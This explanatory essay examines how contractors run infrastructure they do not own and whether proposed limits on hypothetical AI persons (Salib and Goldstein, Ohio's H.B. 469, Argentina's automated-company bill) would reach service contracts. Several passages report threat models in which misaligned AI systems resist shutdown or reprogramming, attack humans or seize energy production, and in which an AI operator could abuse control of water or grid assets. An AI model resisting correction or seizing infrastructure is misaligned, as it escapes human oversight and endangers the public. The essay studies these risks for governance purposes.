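# Operating critical infrastructure without owning it: AI systems as contractors and managed service providers

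## What does it mean to operate infrastructure without owning it?

Critical infrastructure is equipment that a society cannot do without for long, such as power grids, waterworks, and telephone and data networks. Its owners often contract someone else to run it. A city may own its whole water system but pay a company to treat the water, respond to alarms and repair leaks. A grid company may own its substations while an outside firm maintains the computers that control them. In each case the owner keeps legal ownership, but the contractor does the daily work and so gains a good deal of power over the asset.

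Some proposals would give AI systems some legal rights of their own but limit what they may acquire. An AI person would be an AI system that the law allows to make contracts, hold property and sue in its own name. AI persons remain hypothetical. One possible limit on them is an ownership ban, a rule that forbids them to acquire listed assets such as critical infrastructure. The ban would stop an AI person from buying a waterworks but not from running one under contract, so its effectiveness depends on how much an operator can do without owning the asset.

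Suppose a town owns its wells, treatment plant, pumps, tanks and water mains. It does not want to sell them, but it has trouble finding engineers, so it hires an operator to run them for ten years.

### Ownership as a bundle of rights

Ownership consists of several rights that can be separated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) describes title to a tangible thing as typically having four parts. The owner is free to use the thing, within the general law, and has a right to exclusive possession, so everyone else has a duty not to trespass on it or take it. The owner can also license others to do what would otherwise be a trespass, and can transfer the title. These rights let the owner earn income by using the thing and selling what it yields, or by charging others for a licence.

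An operating contract is essentially a licence. It gives the operator the right to use the plant, and may also give it a right to income by letting it collect the water bills and keep some of the money. It can also transfer some or all of the right to exclude others, since whoever guards the gate and issues the passwords decides who else gets in. The town keeps the right to sell the plant, because an operator that could sell it and keep the proceeds would effectively own it. A contract can therefore transfer most of what makes ownership useful, but only for a fixed term, after which the town has the right to take everything back.

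Philosophers disagree about whether property is a bundle of rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some see it instead as a substantial relation between a person and a thing, and resist dividing it into separate rights. Those who accept the bundle usually treat the right to exclude others as its most important part, while the legal theorists Katz and Dagan put more weight on the owner's power to set the agenda for a resource. The waterworks contract affects a central part of ownership on either view. The town gives up much of its power to exclude when it hands over the gate and the passwords. How much of its agenda-setting power it gives up depends largely on whether the contract prescribes the operator's methods or only the results.

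### The right to decide and the ability to act

No contract can cover every decision that will come up at a waterworks in ten years, and economists have based a theory of ownership on this fact. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties list, and residual rights, which cover everything else. It defines ownership as the purchase of the residual rights. The owner therefore has residual control, which is the right to decide whatever contract and law leave undecided. For example, suppose a publisher orders a certain number of copies from a printer, and new information then makes another print run profitable. If the contract has no clause about a second run, the owner of the press decides whether to print it. *An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm* gives an example closer to a waterworks, in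 which the owner of a plant, subject to custom and law, chooses the maintenance policy and the speed of the production line when the contract doesn't specify them.

In Grossman and Hart's formal model, two firms sign a contract at date 0, and each then invests in the relationship. At date 1, the owner of each asset chooses how to run it, or gives up that choice for a payment in a costless renegotiation. Grossman and Hart write the choice as *q* and assume it is too complex to fix in advance. Because the owner can hold out for a better share at date 1, ownership affects how much each firm is willing to invest at date 0.

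Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduce ownership to the power to exclude others from an asset, and ask how that power affects the people who work with it. In their example, a yacht's chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that one rich customer will value at 240, but the skill is useless anywhere else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the customer. An even three-way split gives him 80, which is less than his cost, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is easy to replace, so the chef splits the 240 only with the customer, and his 120 covers his cost. Whoever can later exclude the chef from the yacht therefore influences whether he invests now. A town that owns its infrastructure has a similar hold over an operator that wants its contract renewed, though the hold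 is weak when the contract has nine years left, unless the town can end the contract early.

Grossman and Hart treat an outside contractor as no different from an employee if the firm provides all the tools and other assets the contractor uses. The distinction matters to them only when the contractor has important assets of its own. An independent insurance agent, for example, differs from an employed one more in owning the client list than in how they are paid. By that test, a town that owns the plant, the control software and the operating records gives up little by hiring an operator, but it gives up more if the operator brings its own software and keeps the records.

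But all of this concerns the right to decide. Operational control is the practical ability to change what an asset does from hour to hour, such as by opening a breaker, dosing a chemical or rerouting traffic. In a modern plant, operators exercise it through operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. In practice, it belongs to whoever has privileged access, meaning credentials to change a system's settings, software or users. Grossman and Hart don't need to distinguish the right from the ability. They "virtually define ownership as the power to exercise control", and the owner in their model has both the right and the power to choose *q*. Their model also gives both sides the same information.

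Those assumptions can fail together at the waterworks. Suppose a lorry spills solvent near the wells one night and the contract has no clause on spills. The town has the right to decide whether to shut the intake, which would leave half the town without water. But the operator's control room receives the alarm, and the operator's accounts can close the valve. Unless the town has its own login and someone awake who can use it, the operator will decide before the town hears of the spill. Residual control and operational control can therefore sit with different parties, and ownership is poor evidence of who can close the valve. This is not a defect in the theory, which sets out to explain why firms buy one another.

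### From the repair contract to the concession

The World Bank orders public-private partnerships by how involved the private party is and how much risk it takes. The list below follows that idea and adds two arrangements from computing. In remote vendor access, a manufacturer logs in remotely to maintain equipment it sold. In a managed service, a managed service provider (MSP) runs networks or computer systems for clients, usually remotely and for many at once. Terms vary between contracts, especially on credentials, so each entry describes only a common pattern.

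| Arrangement | Who decides | Who holds the credentials | Who employs the staff | Who bears the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair contract | Owner; the contractor chooses how to do the job | Owner; at most a temporary account for the contractor | Owner, except the repair crew | Owner, apart from faulty work |
| Remote vendor access | Owner; the vendor handles updates and faults in its own equipment | Owner and vendor | Owner, except the vendor's technicians | Owner, beyond the vendor's warranty |
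| Managed service | Owner sets policy; the provider makes the daily technical decisions | Provider, often with administrator rights | Provider for the systems it runs | Mostly the owner; the provider may owe refunds for poor service |
| Operation-and-maintenance contract | Operator from day to day; owner on tariffs and large investments | Operator, sometimes alongside the owner | Usually the owner, under the operator's managers | Mostly the owner; the operator may lose part of its fee |
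| Lease | Operator; owner on investment | Operator | Usually the operator | Operator for running costs and unpaid bills; owner for investment |
| Concession | Concessionaire, within service standards and tariff limits | Concessionaire | Concessionaire | Concessionaire, including most investment risk |

The World Bank's *Civil Works and Service Contracts* covers limited contracts, under which utilities buy spare parts, have pipes laid or contract out a single service such as customer service. An operation-and-maintenance (O&M) contract goes much further: the contractor runs and repairs an asset that the client still owns. According to the World Bank's *Structuring Management, Operation and Maintenance Services*, contracts of this kind generally last two to five years and pay a fixed fee, sometimes with a part that depends on performance. The client's employees usually do not move to the contractor,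 which only adds a layer of management above them. This often causes problems because the staff may keep looking to their employer for instructions.

The work can extend well beyond machinery. The Commonwealth's *Design Build Operate Maintain Agreement* (2025), a model contract, includes repair, replacement, inventory and "Financial, Administrative and Regulatory Management" among the operations services. An operator on these terms may handle much of the paperwork an owner would use to learn how the plant is doing.

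Under a lease, the operator collects its income from consumers and pays the owner a rent that is usually fixed, however many bills go unpaid. Under an affermage, a similar French arrangement, the operator is assured of its fee and passes a surcharge on to the owner, who bears the risk that receipts fall short. According to the World Bank's *Leases and Affermage Contracts*, both typically last 8 to 15 years, and the public authority remains responsible for financing investment.

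A concession is a long-term right to run an asset and collect its revenue, after which the asset returns to the owner. According to the World Bank's *Concessions Build-Operate-Transfer (BOT) and Design-Build-Operate (DBO) Projects*, the usual term is 25 to 30 years, and the concessionaire finances investment and bears the risk of the assets' condition, although the authority typically remains responsible for replacing the larger ones. The concessionaire must deliver a service to set standards but decides how to do so. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the authority formally keeps its residual rights, but they cover much less because it has given away the choice of method. In arrangements that go further than a concession, the private party acquires title. In a build-operate-transfer project, the company owns the new plant until it hands it over. Divestiture, the sale of the utility itself, is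 at the far end of the range in the World Bank's *Approaches to Private Participation in Water Services* (2006).

Operational control does not rise evenly along this order. Anyone with administrator rights over the pump controllers can stop the pumps, whether they hold a one-year service agreement or a thirty-year concession. Even a vendor's maintenance account may be enough if the owner has not restricted it. From the O&M contract upwards, the increases are mostly financial: the operator takes a larger share of the revenue, is more exposed to loss and has a greater duty to invest. Hart and Moore make a related distinction between control over an asset and a claim on its profits, and note that a firm can always obtain a claim on profits by contract. The order was made for sorting financial risk, so it is a weak guide to who could cut off a town's water. It also leaves out the number of clients.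 An MSP with modest rights at each of two hundred utilities may have more aggregate control (the total capacity or number of users that one operator can affect) than a concessionaire with full rights at one.

### Three places for an AI system

An AI system can come into these arrangements as the owner's tool, as a contractor's tool or as a contractor in its own right.

When the AI system is the owner's tool, it is a piece of equipment. The town buys software that sets the chlorine dose and the pump schedule, its engineers supervise the software, and the town is responsible for the results much as it would be for a faulty pump. The software may control much of the operation, but it has no contract with anyone.

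A human-owned contractor may instead win the O&M contract and use an AI system to do the work. The company signs it, carries insurance, employs the people on call and pays damages if the water becomes unsafe. The town may never learn how many operating decisions the AI system made. Existing contract law can handle this arrangement because it already recognises every party to the agreement.

An AI person would itself sign the contract. Only this arrangement needs new law, to let an AI system hold contractual rights and owe contractual duties. All three arrangements could use the same software, credentials and chlorine doses, but they differ in who is responsible for them. A town that distrusts a contractor's software can press the company to replace it and keep the same engineers. An AI person is both the operator and the software, so the town could only stop dealing with it entirely, not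 dismiss a part of it. Hart and Moore describe a buyer of services from another firm as being in the same position.

Suppose the town's operator is an AI person working under an O&M contract. Ten years is long for such a contract, though the World Bank observes that longer agreements are becoming more common in water and energy where a lease or concession would be too politically sensitive. The town keeps title, sets the water tariff and pays for new mains. It pays the AI person a fixed fee and a bonus for meeting targets on purity, pressure and leakage. A step-in right lets the town take over operation during a failure or breach. The AI person acquires no asset that an ownership ban would list, but it has the administrator accounts for the control system and decides which wells to draw on, how much chlorine to add and when to take a pump out of service.

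The fitters and laboratory staff stay on the town's payroll but take their daily instructions from the AI person. Their divided loyalty, which the World Bank describes as a nuisance, offers some protection here because a fitter who receives a strange order can call the town hall before carrying it out. The dosing pump lacks this protection because it takes its settings directly from the control system.

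## What limits on AI persons have been proposed, and do they reach service contracts?

An AI person could not sign the town's operating contract today, because AI systems cannot make enforceable contracts. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that the law should give AI systems rights, including the right to make such contracts, in order to protect humans. Legislators in Ohio and some other US states have proposed laws that would bar AI systems from being legal persons. Argentina's government has proposed a company that AI systems could run with no human shareholders.

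### Why trade is meant to pay better than conflict

Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems that can plan over long periods, do most economically valuable work, and have goals that differ from humans' goals. Under present law, such a system is its developer's property. The developer has good reason to shut down or reprogram a system that only partly shares its goals, and the system has reason to resist, since either step would stop it from achieving its own goals.

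Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if they had stayed at peace.

A promise not to fight would not help, because no one could enforce it. If one side broke the promise and won, there might be no courts left, or nobody left to sue. But a court can enforce an ordinary sale. In the paper's example, a seller has goods worth 1 to her, and a buyer values them at 6 and could pay 3. Without a contract, the buyer does best to take the goods and keep her money, and the seller does best to take the money and keep the goods. Neither trusts the other, so they don't trade, and each has a payoff of 1. With an enforceable contract, a court can make the defaulting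 side pay, so each side gets 3 by performing and only 2 by breaching.

The full model combines the two games. In each round either side may trade or attack, and an attack ends the game. Each trade earns each side 3, so after 1,667 rounds of trade each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack. This calculation leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just require more rounds, but more rounds may not be enough. If each round's gain counts for a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. At these payoffs, a less patient AI system would never earn enough from trade to match a surprise attack. The payoffs are only illustrative, but whether trade is worth more than attack does depend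 on how patient the AI system is.

Even with patient players, peace is only one of two stable outcomes, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. This is one reason Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before AI systems become dangerous. Humans would be giving something up, which would show that they mean to cooperate.

Contract rights are of little use alone. An AI person also needs property rights, or anyone could take its earnings. It needs to be able to sue for torts (wrongful harms such as deliberate damage), or people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms. Companies already have all of these rights. Salib and Goldstein think trade could continue even if AI systems became better than humans at every task. A system that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its computing power for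 work it valued more. If it were short of energy, which people also need, it would have reason to seize the world's power production instead of trading.

The model treats a contract to run a waterworks as one more small trade, because it is an ordinary exchange of services for money, but the stakes may be much larger. The model relies on courts being able to remedy a breach. A court can award damages against an operator that has poisoned a town's water, but it can't undo the poisoning, and an operator with hundreds of client towns could do far more harm than any damages would cover. A contract of that size therefore has some of the same weakness as the promise not to fight.

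### The duties that come with the rights

Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI person might use its earnings to become more dangerous. They think rights would increase overall risk only if a moderately powerful system used those rights to become so powerful that it had little to fear from conflict with humans and nothing to gain from trading with them. To prevent this, they would withhold some rights and attach duties to the rest.

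One proposal would deny AI systems the right to improve themselves and, since software is easy to copy, the right to reproduce. It would also deny them comprehensive privacy rights, which could let them hide new capabilities. It makes no firm recommendation on political rights such as voting.

Salib and Goldstein suggest the duties only briefly. The law could forbid AI persons from improving their own capabilities without human oversight, from getting better at certain tasks that humans still do best, and from investing in political influence or weapons. To make these rules enforceable, it could require AI persons to disclose information to regulators, log how they use computing power, cooperate with monitoring and share copies of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Salib and Goldstein would base penalties on how far a violation moved the AI person towards ungovernable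 power, because many violations would not yet have harmed anyone. The law could also bar an offender from certain transactions, much as a dishonest lawyer loses his licence.

These duties would not put critical infrastructure off limits. The article mentions power grids as something a hostile AI system might disable. A ban on owning infrastructure would fit easily beside the duty on weapons, but Salib and Goldstein do not propose one. The Ohio bill would go further and bar AI systems from owning any property, including infrastructure. Press accounts of Argentina's bill mention no ban on owning infrastructure. None of these proposals would let AI persons own property in general but not critical infrastructure, so a ban of that kind is hypothetical here.

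The general principle behind the duties might still cover some infrastructure. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AI persons should keep their rights only while "refraining from using their amassed resources to increase their ability to harm humans". Buying a waterworks uses resources and gives the buyer a new way to do harm, as does a concession, under which the operator finances most of the investment. An O&M contract is harder to fit under this wording because the town supplies the plant and pays the operator, so the AI person's resources would grow as it gained the ability to harm the town.

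Barring offenders from certain transactions could cover service contracts. If an AI person broke one of its duties, a court could forbid it to operate any utility, whether or not it owned the utility. This penalty would apply only after an offence. The disclosure duties could help earlier if they required AI persons to report their operating contracts, since a regulator could then add up how much infrastructure each one controlled. Salib and Goldstein don't specify what the disclosures would include. A ban on all service contracts would cover the operator directly, but it would also remove much of the trade their argument depends on.

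### Ohio's bill and the other state exclusions

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, would deny AI systems "any form of legal personhood". Its definition of AI covers any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike functions such as learning or problem solving, and explicitly includes systems that follow fixed rules. The definition would probably cover software that schedules a town's pumps.

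Section 1357.04 would void the appointment of an AI system as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role within any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity". This probably does not cover an AI system that runs a waterworks under contract. Such a system does manage the waterworks, but the section lists "manager" alongside officers and directors, who govern a company, which suggests that the word refers to a similar post. "Within" also fits a member of the organisation better than an outside contractor. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written for the Ohio legislature's research service, summarises the section as a prohibition on leadership positions in business entities, and an AI system that sets the chlorine dose under contract holds no such position. The answer would be less clear if the town owned a water company and made the AI system its superintendent.

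Under section 1357.05, the law could not recognise an AI system as capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property of any kind. Since the section already covers owning and holding title, "controlling" should add something, and on a broad reading it would include whoever runs the pumps. But the bill doesn't define the word or adopt any of the tests of control from other areas of law. The section also concerns legal recognition, so a court can refuse to recognise an AI system as the legal controller of a valve while the software continues to open and close it.

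Other parts of the bill support a narrow reading. Section 1357.05 attributes assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with an AI system" to a responsible person, so its drafters evidently expected AI systems to manage assets. Section 1357.07 requires owners to oversee any AI system that could reasonably be expected to affect human welfare, property or public safety. That duty would make little sense if the bill prohibited such systems from operating anything important.

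The Ohio General Assembly's bill has no section on contracts, but an AI system without legal personhood could not be a party to one. The town's AI person could not exist under Ohio law if the bill passed. A human-owned company could still win the same contract and use the same software to run the plant. If the software caused harm, the bill would void any attempt to hold the AI system liable and would make the "owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible. An "owner" includes anyone who deploys or operates the system, so the company could be responsible even for software it had only rented.

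Claggett, the bill's sponsor, said it would prevent AI systems from being employees or employers, according to WVXU's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* (2026). But the bill has no section on either. Even if it did, an independent contractor is normally neither the client's employee nor its employer.

The bill has not become law. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings between 21 October and 13 November 2025 and no vote. The Alliance for Secure AI testified in favour, and TechNet, a technology industry group, testified against. Claggett, who chairs the committee, said in November 2026 that none of its eight AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. One of the eight would prevent marriage to an AI system, as House Bill 469 would. Legislators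 had until mid-December to act.

The number of states that have enacted a law excluding AI from personhood is harder to establish. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) names Idaho, Utah, Washington, South Carolina and Missouri as states where similar legislation "has passed or been proposed", but doesn't separate laws from bills. The Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, wants to stop companies from shifting blame onto software, for example after a crash involving a self-driving car. An exclusion written for that purpose keeps a human or a company responsible for what the software does, but doesn't limit what they can let the software operate.

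### Argentina's automated companies

In May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace Argentina's general companies law, in force since 1972. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes the bill's new category of non-human corporation, which AI agents or robots would run. Such a corporation could sign contracts and hold assets, and human shareholders would be optional.

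iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains that this company would hold the rights, obligations and assets, while the AI would remain software without legal personality. The company would therefore not quite be an AI person, but the practical difference may be small if the software makes nearly all the company's decisions.

The bill provides for two forms. An automated company would run its business through algorithms or AI agents and would not need employees for its ordinary operation. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) would follow programmed rules and could keep its records on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. iProfesional cites researchers at the University of Buenos Aires who concluded that the original text allowed a company's board to consist of AI agents.

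Humans would keep some liability. According to The Next Web, even the DAO would need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature, a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, and, where anti-money-laundering rules apply, a human compliance officer. A director who configures or supervises an AI system would remain responsible for what it does.

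These safeguards could be weak for a waterworks contract. If the promoter is liable only for obligations that exist at formation, an operating contract the company signs two years later would not be covered. The legal representative could sign that contract without knowing how the software sets the chlorine dose. If the software then made people ill, and no director had supervised it, the town might have to rely on the company's own assets, and an O&M operator needs few because the client owns the plant.

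Milei has compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire, and he warned that removing accountable humans creates a gap in liability. Milei answered that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because regulators would have a named entity to deal with. He has a point, since a regulator must identify an operator before it can inspect or fine it, but registering a company doesn't limit how many utilities it can run.

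The bill met opposition in the Senate. Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas* (2026) reports on a letter from more than thirty civil society organisations. The letter says that specialists at committee hearings between June and August warned that no one could attribute liability to a system without an identifiable human behind each relevant decision. It also says that Federico Sturzenegger, the minister promoting the reform, called the proposal an "experiment", and that Argentina's main industrial association asked the government to withdraw both new forms.

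In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced that the bloc would change the bill to require automated companies to have responsible humans. C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas* reported in September that the change had not appeared and that the bill was still in committee.

The organisations asked Bullrich to delete article 14, on automated companies, and articles 258 to 265, on DAOs. They also want article 102 to require documentation and prior human authorisation for any significant corporate act taken through AI. That would surely cover signing a ten-year operating contract, but probably not changing the chlorine dose, even though that decision could hurt someone. Even with this change, article 102 might therefore require human approval of the contract but not of day-to-day operating decisions.

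### How the texts apply to four arrangements

The table applies each proposal to four ways of gaining power over a waterworks. For comparison, it begins with a simple ban on acquiring listed assets, including waterworks. The Argentine entries are based on press accounts of the original bill and do not cover any separate rules on who may bid for public contracts.

| Text | Purchase | Concession | O&M contract | Remote access | Words that decide it |
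|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ownership ban | Barred | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | "Acquire" and "asset" |
| Salib and Goldstein: specific duties | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | The investment limits cover only "political influence or weapons" |
| Salib and Goldstein: general condition | Probably barred | Probably barred | Unclear | Unclear | "Using their amassed resources" |
| Ohio General Assembly: AI system as the party | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred | No "form of legal personhood" |
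| Ohio General Assembly: human-owned company using AI | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | The "owner or user" is responsible for harm |
| Argentina's bill: AI-run company | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | The company can sign contracts and hold assets |

Concessions are the difficult case for an ownership ban, because the authority may keep title throughout. The ban would then apply only if a court treated the concession as an acquisition. Legislators could settle this by listing concessions in the ban. The ban would cover a build-operate-transfer project from the start, since the company has title to the new plant.

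Ohio's bill is the only text that clearly keeps an AI system from becoming the operator under an O&M contract, because it prevents the system from being a party to any contract. The word "controlling" adds little. The bill would not keep software away from the pumps, since a company with human owners could still install it.

If both bills became law, they could also leave the validity of a contract in doubt. Suppose an Argentine automated company with AI agents on its board offered to run a town's waterworks in Ohio. The company itself is not software, so the Ohio bill's exclusion from personhood might not apply to it. But section 1357.04 would void the appointment of AI directors within "any corporation", with no express exception for foreign ones. If the company's human representative signed the contract on the board's instructions, an Ohio court would have to decide whether anyone had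 validly authorised the signature. The bill doesn't settle the question, and the town might discover the problem only when it tried to enforce the contract.

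## How do contractors come to run grids, water systems and telecom networks?

Arrangements like the one in the imaginary town are common, and some are far larger. PJM Interconnection directs the high-voltage grid for 67 million people in the United States but owns no power lines. In France, contractors run the drinking water service for about half the population. Ericsson, a Swedish equipment maker, ran the telephone networks of the American carrier Sprint for seven years.

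### Directing other companies' power lines

PJM is a regional transmission organisation, which means it coordinates many companies' lines as a single grid. According to PJM's *Comments on DOE 2026 Draft National Transmission Needs Study* (2026), its territory covers 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM reported that its system had 88,417 miles of lines and about 186 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of 2025.

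The companies that own the lines have transferred to PJM what the industry calls functional control. Under PJM's *Consolidated Transmission Owners Agreement* (2013), each owner gives PJM "the responsibility to direct the operation" of its lines but still physically operates and maintains them. PJM's *Proposed Amendments to the Consolidated Transmission Owners Agreement* (2024) leaves the recital on functional control unchanged.

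Running the grid in PJM's region takes at least two control rooms. Staff in PJM's control room watch power flows across the region and tell power stations how much to produce. If a line is close to overloading, they usually first raise output at some stations and lower it at others. If that isn't enough, they instruct the line's owner to switch equipment in or out, and someone in the owner's control room opens the breaker. The owner's staff hold the credentials, but PJM has the authority to tell them what to do. At the waterworks on the night of the solvent spill, by contrast, the town had the right to decide, but only the operator could act.

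PJM has authority over decisions that an owner would normally make. An owner that wants to take a line out of service for more than five working days should give at least six months' notice and try to give a year's. PJM can refuse or reschedule any outage if the grid's reliability requires it. It can also reject an owner's change to a line's rating (the amount of power the line may carry), and PJM's figure applies during the dispute.

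The owners keep the right to build, finance, sell and retire their lines, and to ask the federal regulator for the revenue they need. They also keep every right they have not specifically transferred, which is close to a definition of residual control. In an emergency they must follow PJM's instructions, but an owner may take or refuse any action if it thinks this is necessary to prevent injury or property damage. An owner can leave on 90 days' notice, but only after it has made other arrangements for the service and taken its withdrawal through the regulator.

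A 2018 sale illustrates how little a change of ownership may affect control. AMP Transmission acquired some lines in PJM's region and had to take over from another company, American Transmission Systems, certain operating duties that PJM assigns to owners. But PJM (2018) told the regulator that it had kept functional control of the lines after the purchase and would keep it for the foreseeable future. A ban on ownership by AI persons would have stopped the purchase if AMP Transmission had been one, but it would not have stopped an AI person in PJM's role from controlling the lines, because PJM did not own them.

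PJM collects charges from the grid's users, pays the owners what they are due and recovers its own costs through fees rather than taking a share of the profits. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission encouraged companies that own power lines to put an independent body in charge of them, because many also own power stations and could use the lines to favour their own stations over a competitor's. PJM is unusual in being used for its neutrality, and it operates under much closer regulation than an ordinary contractor. Public owners in Puerto Rico and on Long Island have hired ordinary private contractors to run their grids.

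### Wind farms, solar farms and batteries

Contractors also often run the power stations that receive a grid operator's instructions. A wind farm's owner, for example, may be an investment fund with no engineers. It typically signs an operations and maintenance contract with the turbine manufacturer or a specialist firm, which sends technicians to the site and monitors the turbines from a control centre that may be in another country.

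Each turbine's own controller adjusts the blades from second to second. Staff at the control centre do what the controller can't, which includes restarting a turbine after a fault, stopping one that is vibrating too much, and capping the farm's output when the grid operator asks for less power. They need credentials that can stop and start every turbine on the site. The manufacturer often has a separate account for changing the turbines' software, while the owner may have little more than a screen that displays output. The owner usually approves the yearly budget and expensive replacements, such as a new gearbox. It pays the contractor a fixed annual fee per turbine or megawatt, and the contractor pays compensation if the turbines are out of order for more than an agreed share of the year. Solar farms use much the same arrangement, with inverters (which convert the panels' current for the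 grid) in place of turbines.

With grid batteries, the contractor also decides when to trade. A battery earns money by charging when power is cheap and discharging when it is expensive, and by standing ready to correct small imbalances on the grid. Many owners leave this to an optimisation firm, whose software forecasts prices, bids in the electricity markets and sends the resulting schedule to the battery's controller. The owner approves trading in advance by setting limits, for instance on how many times a year the battery may fully charge and discharge, since heavy use wears it out and may void the warranty. Within those limits, the owner does not approve individual trades, which may come every few minutes.

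The optimiser may take a percentage of the battery's revenue, sometimes after guaranteeing the owner a minimum. Under a tolling agreement, it pays the owner a fixed rent and keeps what the battery earns, so it bears the price risk.

These firms can gain control of a lot of capacity by running many small sites, even if no single owner hands over anything that looks important to the country. Suppose an optimiser has twenty clients, each with a 50-megawatt battery. If its software switched all of them from full charging to full discharging, the grid would have to absorb a change of 2,000 megawatts, about twice the output of a large nuclear reactor.

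### Water: the O&M contract and the French lease

Under an O&M contract like the town's, the operator first inspects the works with the town and records the condition of the pumps and mains, so that the two can later agree on who caused any damage. It then appoints a manager and takes over the control system. On an ordinary day, its shift operator checks tank levels, chlorine and the clarity of the water, starts and stops pumps, sends samples to the laboratory and fills in the log. At night, alarms may go to a phone. The town approves the tariff, the budget and any purchase above a set amount, but the operator makes routine decisions, such as how much chlorine to add, without consulting it.

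A French lease, or affermage, makes the operator responsible for the customers too. The company reads the meters, sends the bills and generally employs the staff, who are transferred or seconded from the authority. The World Bank lists other features that affect who knows what about the works. The operator keeps the asset register, manuals and maintenance records. In some affermages it also designs and manages the investment programme that the authority pays for, so it can shape the owner's largest decisions. The parties review tariffs, costs and performance every four or five years. Towards the end of the term, the contract typically requires a minimum amount of maintenance or replacement, because an operator about to leave has little reason to look after the equipment.

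Suppose customers owe €1 million in a year, of which €700,000 is the operator's fee and €300,000 is a surcharge for the town's investments, but they pay only €900,000. Under an affermage, the operator still keeps its €700,000 and the town gets €200,000. If the same operation ran under an ordinary lease with a fixed rent of €300,000, the town would get its full rent and the operator would be left with €600,000.

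French law supplies many of an affermage's terms, so the contract itself can be fairly short. According to a hearing record of the Assemblée nationale (2021), France's lower house of parliament, a 2016 ordinance renamed the delegation of a public service a "concession", a contract that gives an operator the right to run a service and transfers the operating risk to it. The category can include leases under which the operator finances no major works, so a legislator who added concessions to an ownership ban might cover many more operators in France than in a country that uses the World Bank's narrower meaning.

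Dequesne and Portela, who compile the figures of France's national observatory of water services, count 9,623 drinking water services in 2024. Public bodies run 69% of them directly, serving 48% of the population. Contractors run the other 31%, roughly 3,000 services, which serve 52%. They also run 24% of sewerage services, which serve 38% of the population. Local authorities report these data themselves, and 2024 was the first year state officials did not check them for consistency, so small changes from earlier years may mean little.

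The two shares differ because contractors tend to run the larger systems. Tristan Mathieu, who spoke for the private water companies at another hearing of the Assemblée nationale (2021), said that most French services had always been under direct public management and that delegated contracts tended to cover the bigger ones. Very small services also distort the count, because authorities with fewer than 3,500 inhabitants have 74% of the services but only 6% of the population. The population figure is therefore the better measure for assessing risk. Even that figure understates the concentration, because three companies, Veolia, Suez and Saur, hold most of the delegated contracts.

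### Bharti Airtel hands over its network

Bharti Tele-Ventures, which trades as Airtel, was India's largest mobile operator in early 2004, with nearly six million mobile customers in a fast-growing market. In February it signed a three-year contract, worth about $400 million, for Ericsson to supply equipment and run the network. About 250 of Bharti's technical experts moved to Ericsson's Indian company. The contract covered 13 of India's telecom licence areas, known as circles, and Rediff's *Bharti, Ericsson in $400m network outsourcing deal* (2004) described it as the first such deal in the world. That can't be true of outsourced network operation in general, since Ericsson later claimed to have done this since the early 1990s. The payment method was probably the more original part of the deal.

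Airtel stopped ordering individual pieces of equipment and began paying suppliers, including Nokia Siemens Networks, for network capacity as it used it. In the interview *Don Price, Director Of Technology, Bharti Airtel* (Hibberd, 2008), Price said he wanted to buy capacity in erlangs, a unit of telephone traffic, because that was what he sold. The suppliers agreed only on condition that they also ran the network, because they would be paid by use and could not let Airtel leave their equipment half idle.

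Price illustrated the effect with the example of a new network in Mumbai. His own engineers would ask for 750 radio sites, and under the old system a supplier would recommend 1,000 because it earned money on each one. When the supplier had to bear the cost of extra equipment, it found that 500 were enough. Airtel still owned the equipment and carried it on its books.

By 2008 Airtel had no operations and maintenance staff. About 200 people oversaw a network with some 70,000 base stations and more than 60 million subscribers. They decided where Airtel needed coverage, approved designs and equipment specifications, and checked the contractors against performance targets such as dropped calls. The contractors planned the network, answered the alarms and ran their proprietary tuning tools around the clock. Airtel had previously paid for such tools once every year or two. By Grossman and Hart's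 test, which is whether a contractor brings important assets of its own, these contractors would be quite different from employees.

Price said that congestion and dropped calls had both improved. He had argued against the plan throughout an 18-month internal debate, which makes his change of mind more credible, though by then he was also defending his own department's results. He acknowledged that because the contractors earned a fixed amount and could raise their profit only by cutting costs, they hired subcontractors, who sometimes hired others. Price described going into meetings to find that a stranger six months out of college was designing his network. He decided that this didn't matter as long as the targets were met. But contractors may meet a dropped-call target while the owner doesn't know who has access to its equipment.

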